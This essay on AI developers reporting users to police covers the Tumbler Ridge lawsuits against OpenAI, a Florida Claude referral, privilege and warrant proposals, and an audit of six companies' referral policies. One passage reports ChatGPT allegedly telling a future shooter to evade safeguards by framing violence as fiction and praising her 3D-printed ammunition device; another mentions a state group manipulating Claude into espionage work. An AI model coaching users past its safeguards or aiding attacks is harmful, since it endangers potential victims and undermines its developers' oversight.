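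Her own count of state laws is a reason for some caution. Twenty-nine US states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 only permit it, and four recognise no such duty. A strict duty on AI companies would therefore require more of a content reviewer than the law requires of a therapist in 21 states.

Lior would consider extending the duty to users who endanger themselves, which would go further than OpenAI's referral policy did in 2025. She discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026 by a father who says Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to his complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Calling the police may be a poor response in such a case. Lior suggests that users could name an emergency contact, which would let a developer act without telling the government.

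### What the plaintiffs want

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed the first seven lawsuits in federal court in Northern California. In September 2026, 30 more plaintiffs, including school staff and students, brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Vancouver law firm Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott represents them. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported.

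British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 21 September. It wants damages to pay for the town's recovery, including mental health care and a replacement for the school where the shooting took place. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, as Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) explained.

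The court order could matter more than the damages. Damages would punish one decision about one account and leave OpenAI to work out how to avoid the next case. With an order, a judge in San Francisco would help write a referral policy that could affect ChatGPT users everywhere. A legislature can at least hear from people other than the two parties. Sharma has also called for "strong national safeguards", according to *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026). Canadian legislators have taken up the question in Bill C-34.

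Some of the allegations have little to do with reporting users to the police. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fictional, and that it praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If that is true, OpenAI may have sold a dangerous product. A court could hold it liable for that without deciding that developers must call the police.

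OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. When newer versions kept giving her safer answers, she complained and said she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. These figures are a decent defence of the model's behaviour but a weaker defence of OpenAI's failure to report her, because the refusals would have given the company many chances to notice her.

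### The state of the suits

As of 8 December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, saying they belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. It argued that the shooting raises questions about the province's own policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Sharma responds that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report. Where the cases are heard could affect the result, because *Tarasoff* is a California ruling that doesn't bind Canadian courts.

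OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that the law did not require it to tell the police anything. It filed the request weeks before the full text became public on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The text came out after Corley refused to seal all of the shooter's conversations. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions for weapons instructions and references to living people. The two sides are still negotiating over the complete chat logs, so outsiders can't yet judge how alarming the account looked in June 2025.

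OpenAI faces the same question in Florida, where the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing it. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence may be easier to make than its defence in the California case, where OpenAI's staff had reviewed the shooter's account and debated what to do.

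### Why pool findings about organised attackers

Threat sharing is useful because each developer may see only part of an attack. A hacking group can write phishing emails with one company's model, fix its malware with another's and run a third on its own computers. A ban removes the group from only one service. If the first developer shares a malicious domain, the others can search their own records for it, and email companies can block it. The police or an intelligence agency may already know who controls the server behind it. This argument doesn't depend on *Tarasoff*, a named victim or a prediction about anyone's state of mind.

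The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that information sharing between AI companies and government is essential. It cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude into doing 80 to 90 percent of the work while people only supervised. Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring.

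The example shows that a developer can hold evidence of a foreign spying operation that the targets may not have noticed, and that the evidence does little for them unless the developer shares it. It doesn't show that pooled findings would have caught the group sooner, because Anthropic caught it by itself. The argument for sharing after detection is therefore stronger than the argument for detecting attacks jointly.

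Experts also rate sharing highly. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society and held a workshop to rank possible projects. Better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI companies, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. These rankings reflect the informed opinions of more than 20 participants and don't measure what sharing achieves. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

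Extending this argument to individual users would be a mistake. Van Rootselaar said she would move to another AI model, and a shared list of banned users might have alerted that model's developer. But the list would name many people who had committed no crime, and a wrong entry could lock someone out of every major chatbot. Wrongly listing a domain can also do damage, but the owner can usually get it removed without having to prove that they aren't dangerous.

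### A sharing centre for AI

Companies in several American industries, such as finance, water and healthcare, already exchange warnings through hubs called information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI to promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the White House's national cyber director and the Commerce Department's office for AI standards.

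The proposals differ on who would belong. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want a centre through which the developers of the most advanced models and national security agencies share threat intelligence with each other. They worry mainly about attackers who secretly tamper with models, for example by planting malicious text in training data. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) described a wider channel for companies and government agencies to exchange threat intelligence, software flaws and incident reports. Such a centre would clearly cover attacks on AI systems, but it is less clear how much developers would tell it about hackers who merely use their models.

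The federal centre proposed in the Action Plan does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. In February, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called the plan for it "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date. A separate organisation based at the Kennedy Space Center has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025 (AI-ISAC, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025).

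The government has instead built a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage. AI developers and operators of essential services can join voluntarily to coordinate the repair of software flaws that AI models find. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, companies should still report active attacks through other channels. Gold Eagle can therefore help fix a flaw in a hospital's software, but it isn't designed to receive a developer's intelligence on the gang exploiting that flaw.

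The US government's attention has partly shifted to the White House's new AI task force, which as of 12 November was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). CISA, which was working on the AI centre, has been absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that this could make it harder to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

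Some people who favour sharing think a new federal centre is unnecessary. IT-ISAC, the existing information-sharing centre for information technology companies, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use existing centres, though IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that answer. The Internet Governance Project (2026) objects more broadly that government-run clearinghouses "simply fail to deliver timely, actionable value" and concentrate power, and it cites the poor record of the government's existing automated system for sharing indicators. It also dismisses the idea that competition law stops companies from sharing, because US regulators have said for over two decades that legitimate exchanges of technical threat data are lawful.

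An attacker can replace a malicious domain within hours, so an indicator shared a week later may be useless. This favours direct exchange between companies for technical traces. Governments have more to add when someone needs to identify a foreign spy agency, warn a target or make an arrest. Developers can involve governments without waiting for a new centre, since CISA already has a voluntary programme through which AI companies can share information about incidents.

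## The case for keeping conversations away from the police

On the morning of 26 September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Early the next morning, she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun and that this was a "last chance". Anthropic's software flagged the messages and passed them to human reviewers because of their severity, and the reviewers told the authorities. Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident.

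According to the county's sheriff, Carmine Marceno, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary". *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his warning: "Users need to understand that you are never truly anonymous."

On 30 September the authorities charged her with making a written threat of violence. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) described this as a second-degree felony, and IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026) reported a maximum sentence of 15 years and a bond of $10,000. The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her to answer the charge at an arraignment on 2 November. News outlets do not appear to have reported a plea, verdict or dismissal by early December.

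Most of this account comes from the arrest report. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed it. The company's published policies did allow a disclosure. Its policy on government requests makes an exception for emergencies involving imminent physical harm or death, and its broader privacy policy lets it share data to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (Downing, 2026) counted at least three such conversations that had reached the police since August.

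People who think the police should not have seen those messages are objecting to referrals. They could still accept threat sharing, because a developer can warn others about a malicious domain without revealing what anyone confided.

### A threat with no intended reader

The Logic, a Canadian business news site, observed that many users regard chatbot conversations as private, much like a diary entry or a talk with a friend. People write in diaries about things they would never do. The Florida woman did not send her message to the sheriff or post it where his deputies might see it, and she would have threatened nobody by writing the same words in a paper notebook.

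American criminal law partly supports this view. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threat case must show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. Someone who believes she is writing only to a machine may not have considered how other people would take her words.

Florida's statute also requires that another person be able to view the threat. *She used Claude as a diary* (slabb, 2026), a software developer's blog post, argues that Anthropic's review policy met this requirement by letting staff read flagged chats. The post calls it unsettled whether the statute applies to text that a machine read first. If it does, Anthropic's policy helped turn a private note into a possible crime.

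This is a good argument against the felony charge but a weaker one against the report to the police. A diary entry can be evidence of danger without being a crime. If a flatmate found a notebook entry about shooting deputies, and then another about a new gun, most people would want the flatmate to tell someone. Defenders of privacy can answer that the flatmate found one notebook by chance, while Anthropic uses software to scan all its users' conversations.

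A chatbot also differs from a notebook because it answers. Venting to it about the sheriff is close to thinking aloud, but a user who asks how to get past the building's security is looking for help with an attack.

### What happens after the report

A developer that reports a user can't control what the police do next. Officers may arrive expecting an armed attacker and find someone frightened or confused who would never have acted. Even if prosecutors drop the case, an arrest can mean a night in jail and a lost job.

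The sheriff's office in the Florida case has faced complaints about earlier arrests over written threats. WINK News' *‘Shoddy’ police work led to arrest of autistic child* (2021) described a 12-year-old with autism who spent a night in jail after the office accused him of emailing a threat to his school. WINK News (2022) reported that another child in the county said deputies had handcuffed him and that he faced a felony charge for texting a joke to a friend. Elsewhere in Florida, Daytona Beach police arrested a 15-year-old in October 2026 for allegedly typing "how to kill the president" on a school laptop. She had also typed "im just kidding", according to *Florida teen arrested for typing 'how to kill the president'* (Frigerio, 2026).

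These three cases, all from one state, show that police may treat ambiguous words as a serious crime, even when the writer is a child. A reviewer who refers a troubled user in the hope that someone will check on her could instead start a felony case. However, none of these children was talking to a chatbot, and three cases are too few to estimate how often a referral does harm.

One case in Florida supports referring conversations to the police. A man told ChatGPT about his plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, and OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's database of AI incidents, concludes that the referral plausibly prevented harm. But there was other evidence in that case, and a referral is more likely to cause needless harm when the conversation is the only evidence.

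This argument therefore supports sending a different kind of help more than it supports not reporting at all. A mental health team could visit someone who seems confused and has no weapon. But developers mostly report to police forces, and many places have no such team.

### Products that report their owners

The law professor Eugene Volokh worries about the consequences of a legal duty to report users. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, he responds to an article arguing that companies selling AI psychotherapy apps should have the same duty to warn as human therapists. He finds this legally plausible because judges created the therapists' duty, in *Tarasoff*, and could extend it to software.

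Volokh is sceptical of *Tarasoff*, which imposes a duty on therapists who did nothing to contribute to the violence. But a company that supplies a product often contributes to the harm done with it. Courts already expect people to take reasonable care when they provide something that could help another person do harm, such as a car lent to a dangerous driver.

If a car maker contributes to a crash by supplying the car, a court might ask why the car didn't report its driver to the police as probably drunk when it detected erratic steering. A court could ask the same about Amazon's Alexa and Google's search engine when users seem to be looking for ways to hurt someone. Volokh does not predict that courts will go this far, but he argues that if people have a right not to have their own belongings report them, legislatures or courts may need to protect it from existing negligence law.

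Legislators can draw a line between chatbots and cars. They could limit a duty to report to conversations in which a human reviewer has already found an imminent threat, just as Congress requires reports of child sexual abuse material but not of most other crimes. Judges have more trouble drawing such lines in advance, because each new plaintiff can argue that the next product resembles the last one. Volokh's warning therefore applies more strongly to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits than to a carefully written statute, and it doesn't apply to voluntary referrals like Anthropic's.

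### Whether a duty to report means more watching

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist also opposes mandatory reporting, because he expects it to increase surveillance by companies. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot tells its users and making a company monitor what users tell the chatbot. If a company risks liability for every dangerous message it fails to report, it has a reason to look harder for such messages.

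Geist adds that the same standard would presumably cover emails, texts and documents in cloud storage, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says people would be reluctant to have Google actively monitor their emails and report on them. If the threshold for reporting were low, police could investigate someone over a draft of a short story.

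OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations to enforce their own rules, so a new reporting duty might change less at those companies than at one that doesn't scan. If a company had to report only what its staff already knew, it might scan less. Geist's prediction is most convincing for a law that punishes companies for threats they should have found.

He proposes instead that companies publish their standards for contacting the police and yearly totals of their disclosures. The government could set uniform rules if those standards proved too strict. Canada's Bill C-34 largely follows this approach. According to Geist's *Everything All At Once*, the bill would make services disclose their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and how many notifications they make. A review after five years would consider whether to make reporting compulsory.

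The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, argues in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will still push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. The words "if any" weaken this argument, because a company that never contacts the police could apparently comply by publishing that fact. But the bill would also require a chatbot to respond when a user expresses an intention to kill someone, so the service would need some way to recognise such messages.

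### A legal privilege for conversations with AI

Sam Altman has proposed that conversations with AI should have a legal privilege like those with a doctor or lawyer. A privilege is a rule of evidence that lets someone keep certain communications out of legal proceedings. Altman argues that people now bring ChatGPT the same medical and legal problems they would bring to a professional. Conversations with ChatGPT don't have the same protection, as TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warned.

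A privilege modelled on the existing ones would mainly help users in court, where it might considerably reduce compelled disclosure. In a divorce, for example, a husband's lawyer could not obtain what his wife had told a chatbot about her depression. Prosecutors would also find it harder to use a defendant's chats as evidence.

A legal privilege for conversations with AI would not necessarily prevent a referral, because privilege applies in court and a referral happens outside it. A separate duty of confidentiality stops therapists from volunteering patients' secrets to the police, and that duty has exceptions for danger. *Tarasoff* is the best-known example of such an exception. Lawyers, too, may generally reveal a client's confidences to prevent a death. Altman's proposal has a similar limit. In September 2025, he wrote that threats to someone's life and plans to harm others might still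 go to human reviewers.

Psychotherapist-patient privilege can keep a patient's threats out of court without preventing a warning to the person threatened. In *United States v. Hayes* (2000), a postal worker told his therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor. The supervisor received a warning, and prosecutors charged the man over his threats. A US federal appeals court held that the therapists could not testify about what he had said in treatment, and it upheld the dismissal of the charge. Another federal appeals court, however, has allowed such testimony when disclosure was the only way to prevent the harm.

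Under the rule in *Hayes*, Anthropic could still have reported the Florida woman, and deputies could have gone to her home to check whether she had a gun. But prosecutors would have struggled to convict her on the messages alone. The rule would therefore answer the objection that the state is punishing private thoughts, though it would not prevent police from visiting a disturbed person at home.

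A legal privilege for conversations with AI would do little to protect hackers. Clients lose attorney-client privilege if they seek a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud, and a similar exception would apply to someone who asks Claude Code to write ransomware. Developers could therefore still share most threat intelligence with governments.

A legal privilege for conversations with AI would have drawbacks. Courts protect therapy partly to encourage people to get treatment from trained and licensed professionals. ChatGPT is not one, and people also use it for everyday tasks such as finding a recipe. A privilege could be limited to health and legal questions, but that limit would be hard to apply because a single conversation can cover both a spreadsheet and a suicide attempt. A privilege could also benefit OpenAI in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The families suing the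 company want the shooter's chats as evidence, but a privilege would normally belong to the user, so they might never see the chats unless the law made an exception.

### Requiring a warrant

In a report for the Justice Centre, Hannaford (2026) argues that routine government access to AI conversations would discourage people from testing ideas and exploring doubts. He wants Canada's Parliament to set strong warrant requirements for all state access to personal data and to allow access only where there is a serious, imminent and credible threat.

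Hannaford opposes both Bill C-22, which Canada's government introduced in March 2026, and proposals for a government-owned AI service. The bill would lower the standard police must meet to obtain information about a subscriber, from reasonable grounds to believe there has been a crime to reasonable grounds to suspect one. It could also require online services to keep metadata, such as when and where a customer used the service. Hannaford thinks the bill's definition of a service provider is broad enough to cover AI developers.

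His warrant requirement works well for compelled disclosure, where the police already have a suspect and can explain their suspicions to a judge. It is harder to apply to referrals. The sheriff in Lee County could not have sought a warrant for a conversation he did not know existed, and Anthropic could not have alerted him without disclosing something about the user.

One solution would be to let the developer give the police a short warning but require the police to ask a judge for the conversation itself. A judge can approve a warrant within hours, which would be fast enough for many threats. But the judge would have to rely on the developer's summary, and an officer on the way to a possible shooting would want to know exactly what the person had written.

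### The attack that a ban did not stop

The hardest case for this position is Tumbler Ridge, where banning the shooter's account did not prevent the attack. Geist concedes that, in hindsight, a report to the police would have done more good than a ban. He argues that OpenAI should still be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it.

Hindsight distorts the comparison, because a threshold low enough to catch this shooter would presumably also have caught people who went on to hurt nobody.

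Developers have options besides banning a user or calling the police. Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. Geist calls this the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge. Interrupting the conversation this way avoids sending armed officers to someone's home and offers help when a ban would leave the person alone.

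However, OpenAI says ChatGPT had already recommended professional help to the shooter many times, which gives some reason to doubt that this would have worked. Talking to a counsellor may do more than reading another recommendation, especially for someone who is undecided, but a user determined to kill can leave the chat.

Anyone who opposes all referrals therefore has to accept that some preventable attacks will happen. People already accept a similar tradeoff for private messaging. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* introduces an interview with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, by noting that illegal activity almost certainly takes place on the service without her knowledge. But Signal can't read its users' messages. Silence is much harder to defend when an AI developer's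 reviewer has read a conversation and concluded that someone is about to die.

Few of the critics go that far. Hannaford and Altman both allow an exception for serious threats, and Geist's objection is to compulsory reporting. Critics who allow an exception have to say where it begins. The Canadian law professor Emily Laidlaw, who supports regulating AI platforms, told The Logic that a government taking on this task would have to "very narrowly set down what that threshold would be".

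## The case for a narrow rule published in advance

A middle position is that developers may sometimes report a user to the police, but only under conditions they have published in advance. People who confide in a chatbot would then know roughly what leads to a report, and anyone reported could check whether the company had followed its own rule.

Cheon and colleagues worked out a detailed version of this position in October 2026. They derived eight criteria for a justified referral and checked the public policies of six American companies against those criteria.

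### Privacy as a matter of setting

The criteria rest on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She argues that people always share information in a particular setting, which has norms about where the information may go. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but would feel betrayed if the doctor told the patient's employer. On this view, users who send messages to Anthropic to get an answer have not agreed to let the company pass them to a sheriff.

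Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as consent or confidentiality. Changing any of these creates a new flow that needs its own justification.

Cheon and colleagues divide a referral into five stages: the conversation itself, detection by software, human review, the report to the police, and any later use by prosecutors to punish the user. Each step may seem small, so they compare every stage with the original conversation, not just the stage before it.

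Contextual integrity relies on existing norms, and chatbots are too new to have many. The researchers therefore start from their own principle, that a company should use conversations only to answer the user and must justify any other use. They admit that this is a value judgement, not a finding about what users expect. They accept that companies may scan for abuse if they disclose the scope and standards of the scanning, but they set much stricter conditions for giving conversations to the state.

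The researchers then borrow norms from three older settings: therapy, social media and email. Therapy resembles a chatbot conversation because people reveal dangerous thoughts in both, but a chatbot has no professional duty of secrecy. Companies store and monitor social media posts much as they do chats, but people write posts for others to read. Email, like a chat, is private and stored on a company's servers, but it has a human recipient. The researchers rely mainly on the norms of therapy and email because users don't write chats for other people to read.

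That choice is reasonable, but it settles much of the argument in advance. Someone who thinks a chatbot is more like a monitored social network could reach a looser rule from the same theory.

### The eight criteria

Each criterion is required, presumptive or recommended. A referral that fails a required criterion cannot be justified. A referral that fails a presumptive criterion can be justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published. Recommended criteria give users more protection, but a referral can be justified without meeting them.

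| Criterion | What it demands | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious harm to someone's life or physical safety | Required |
| Imminence | The harm is about to happen | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive |
| Sound judgement | A person decides, using facts in the conversation, and the company has published which facts count | Required |
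| Appropriate recipient | Only risks to others go to the police, and self-harm goes to crisis services | Recommended |
| Minimal information | The company discloses what types of information it sends and sends only what is necessary | Required |
| Control over later use | The state separately controls any use of the conversation itself as grounds for punishment | Recommended |
| Notice | The company publishes its criteria and procedures beforehand, and tells the user about the referral once the danger has passed | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards |

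To set the strength of each condition, Cheon and colleagues compared three sets of American rules that let someone break a confidence to prevent harm: the federal health privacy rules (HIPAA), the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three apply only when the harm is serious and the judgement is based on facts or good faith, so these conditions are required. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so that condition is presumptive.

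All three sets of rules require imminence in some form, but the researchers make it only a presumptive requirement, because a strict one would miss someone who has bought a weapon but hasn't chosen a date. They also require human review, which none of the three does. Both choices are sensible, but they are the researchers' own proposals, and a company could reject them without going against settled law.

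The exception for unclear targets or dates is itself narrow. The conversation must show concrete means and preparations, and a person must confirm that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of doing so. The researchers illustrate the rule with four cases:

- A user pours out anger and writes "I want to kill them", with no weapon, date or preparation. The company makes no referral and may suggest counselling.
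- A user writes that they will hurt a particular person tonight with a knife they have. The company tells the police about the threat and who the user is, but sends nothing else.
- A user has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't set a date or place. The company may refer the user under the exception.
- A user plans to harm their family and then die by suicide. The company tells the police about the danger to the family and directs the user to a crisis service.

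The examples are easier than real cases because they state facts that a reviewer would have to guess, such as whether the knife exists. Human review also takes time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. A company could formally meet the requirement for human review even if its reviewers reached a threat days late.

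Publishing the rule might also help people evade it. The researchers propose that companies publish which facts count, such as a target or a weapon, but not how the detection software works. A careful attacker could then avoid mentioning a weapon, but can already avoid telling a chatbot anything.

The criteria fit threat sharing poorly. A malicious domain raises few of these concerns, but a developer may also want to give the FBI the account details of the criminal behind it. Under the severity criterion, a risk to property alone doesn't justify a referral. A developer that applied this rule to an extortion gang could identify the gang's servers but not its members, unless the attacks also endangered lives. Few people would defend that result, so a narrow rule about violence needs a separate rule for organised crime alongside it, perhaps one based on evidence of an actual attack.

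### What six companies tell their users

To find out how much companies disclose, Cheon and colleagues analysed 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, including privacy policies, terms of service and safety notices. Three evaluators independently judged each company on eight questions, making 48 judgements. The questions covered the first six criteria in the table, plus notice beforehand and notice afterwards. The evaluators left out control over later use because that is a job for the state.

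| Company | Limits referrals to imminent physical danger | Says that a person decides | Names police or government as recipients | Says that it limits what it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, in its safety notice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | No | No |
| Google | No | No | No | No |

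OpenAI's "yes" in the second column depends on which of its documents takes priority. Its April 2026 safety notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to others, which it describes as planned violence. But its US privacy policy, updated in September, also lets it share personal data with governments to protect its own property, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms. OpenAI doesn't tell users which document takes priority.

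The evaluators first treated the broad privacy policies as the companies' real rules, and on that reading no company had narrowed its referrals. They then decided that a document specifically about referrals should override a general one, and rejudged the seven affected answers. This change put OpenAI ahead of the others. As a remedy, the researchers suggest that a company add a sentence to its privacy policy stating that referrals follow the safety notice.

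The other companies give themselves more discretion. Anthropic may share data to prevent serious harm to people or property, and in its terms it reserves the right to report users at its sole discretion. Meta lists seven situations in which it shares information, including emergencies, fraud and the protection of its own property. Microsoft mentions emergencies but may also report crimes against itself, its employees or its customers. It promises to send only "limited information" but doesn't explain the limit, and it isn't clear that the promise covers its chatbot, Copilot.

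None of the six companies discloses which facts decide a referral. OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible" describes how serious a danger must be, but users can't tell from it whether mentioning a gun, a name or a date would be enough. None requires an identifiable target, and none promises to tell users after it has reported them. Yet all except xAI have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data. In an emergency, Google promises to tell them once it learns that the emergency has passed. The companies could make a similar promise about their own referrals.

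OpenAI has not told users what it would send to the police, but it has shown that it can be more specific. In May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, which can alert someone the user has chosen if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI told users that trained staff review every alert and try to do so within an hour, and that the alert leaves out the details of the chat.

All three evaluators agreed on 41 of the 48 final judgements, or 85%, and a two-to-one majority decided the other seven. The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the evaluators co-wrote the paper and followed the same guidelines. Their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, but it does not show that the guidelines are right. Some of the questions were also easy. All three agreed that no company promises to notify users afterwards, but they were unanimous for only three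 companies on what information the company passes on.

The audit also measured what companies publish, not what they do. Anthropic may have strict internal rules that it hasn't made public, and OpenAI may not follow its notice. But the finding that no company publishes its decisive facts holds whichever documents take priority, and any reader can check it.

### Applying the rule to Tumbler Ridge and Florida

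The publication requirements make more sense as a test of a company's policy, while the other criteria can test a particular referral. Taken literally, the criteria would fail every referral that these six companies now make, because publishing the decisive facts is required and none of the companies does it. That would include OpenAI's report on the Florida man who described a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI should not have withheld that report just because its website lacked a list.

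In the Tumbler Ridge case, the future shooter's scenarios involved gun violence, so they met the severity criterion if they were more than fiction. OpenAI employees had also reviewed them. But if the company is right that it saw no credible and imminent planning when it banned her account, the ordinary rule would not have supported a referral.

The exception for concrete preparations might have allowed a referral. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the family of a wounded child accuses OpenAI of having "specific knowledge" of the shooter's long-range planning. The ammunition device that the shooter reportedly discussed with ChatGPT could also count as a concrete preparation. The exception would have applied if she mentioned the device before the ban and reviewers could confirm that she meant to attack people. Outsiders can't tell whether it applied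 without the complete chat logs.

Even then, OpenAI could have followed the rule and stayed silent, because the criteria permit a company to tell the police but don't require it to. Someone who thinks OpenAI had a duty to call would need a further argument, such as the one based on *Tarasoff*.

The case of the Florida woman who allegedly threatened a sheriff's office is easier, and the referral seems justified if the arrest report is accurate. According to the report, her messages to Claude named a target and mentioned a new gun, the words "last chance" suggested she might act soon, and people at Anthropic reviewed the messages before the referral. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic sent only the threatening messages or much more of what she called her diary, so outsiders can't check whether it sent the minimum.

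The criminal charge against her needs a separate justification, because it would punish her for the messages themselves. Cheon and colleagues would require a judge to review the case before the state used a referred conversation in this way. They take the idea from a US law on addiction treatment, which requires prosecutors to get a court order or the patient's consent before using treatment records against the patient. The judge could ask whether the referral had met the main criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack. Prosecutors could still use the conversation in the ordinary way as evidence of another crime.

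Like the psychotherapist privilege in *Hayes*, such a review would restrict the prosecution without stopping deputies from investigating the danger. But only a legislature can create this kind of review, so a company can't provide the same protection by adopting a narrow rule.

### Three ways to put a rule into law

Companies could adopt the eight criteria now, but they have had little reason to. Three policy designs would use the law to push them towards clearer rules. The designs differ in which users they cover and how much they let the company decide.

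New York University's Center on Tech Policy proposes a framework named after two American phone numbers, 988 for mental health crises and 911 for emergencies. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises it. The framework would require chatbot companies to write, publish and follow a policy on responding to signs of violent planning. They would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities after human review. Companies would decide for themselves how to handle conversations that are worrying but not clearly illegal, and 988 could provide support in some cases.

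The NYU framework would hold companies accountable for carrying out their policies in good faith, without imposing a general duty to monitor users. This is fairer to a company than judging it by whether it predicted a particular attack. But a company could write a vague policy and follow it faithfully. Many of the hardest cases would also fall into the middle category. If OpenAI's description of the Tumbler Ridge account is accurate, the framework would have left the decision with OpenAI, which had already decided not to call.

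Part of the support route already exists for people at risk of suicide. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, nearly a dozen US states require companion chatbots to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and connect users to services such as 988. The NYU framework could extend that kind of help to some people thinking about hurting others.

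De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, is concerned with much larger dangers, such as a user who asks for help designing a deadly virus or attacking a power grid. He thinks the government may be justified in requiring companies to monitor for such misuse, and he suggests safeguards that could go with the requirement:

- Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse.
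- Companies could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk.
- Companies would delete the collected data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it.
- Police could not use the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they came across other crimes.
- Independent boards would check that the monitoring didn't expand.
- Users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

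One of his models is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made American banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report large ones. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government couldn't look directly at the records without legal process. De Mello Barreto recognises that chats can reveal far more intimate things than bank records, so courts might demand stronger protection. He says his list is speculation about what that protection could include, and that such extensive safeguards may prove unnecessary.

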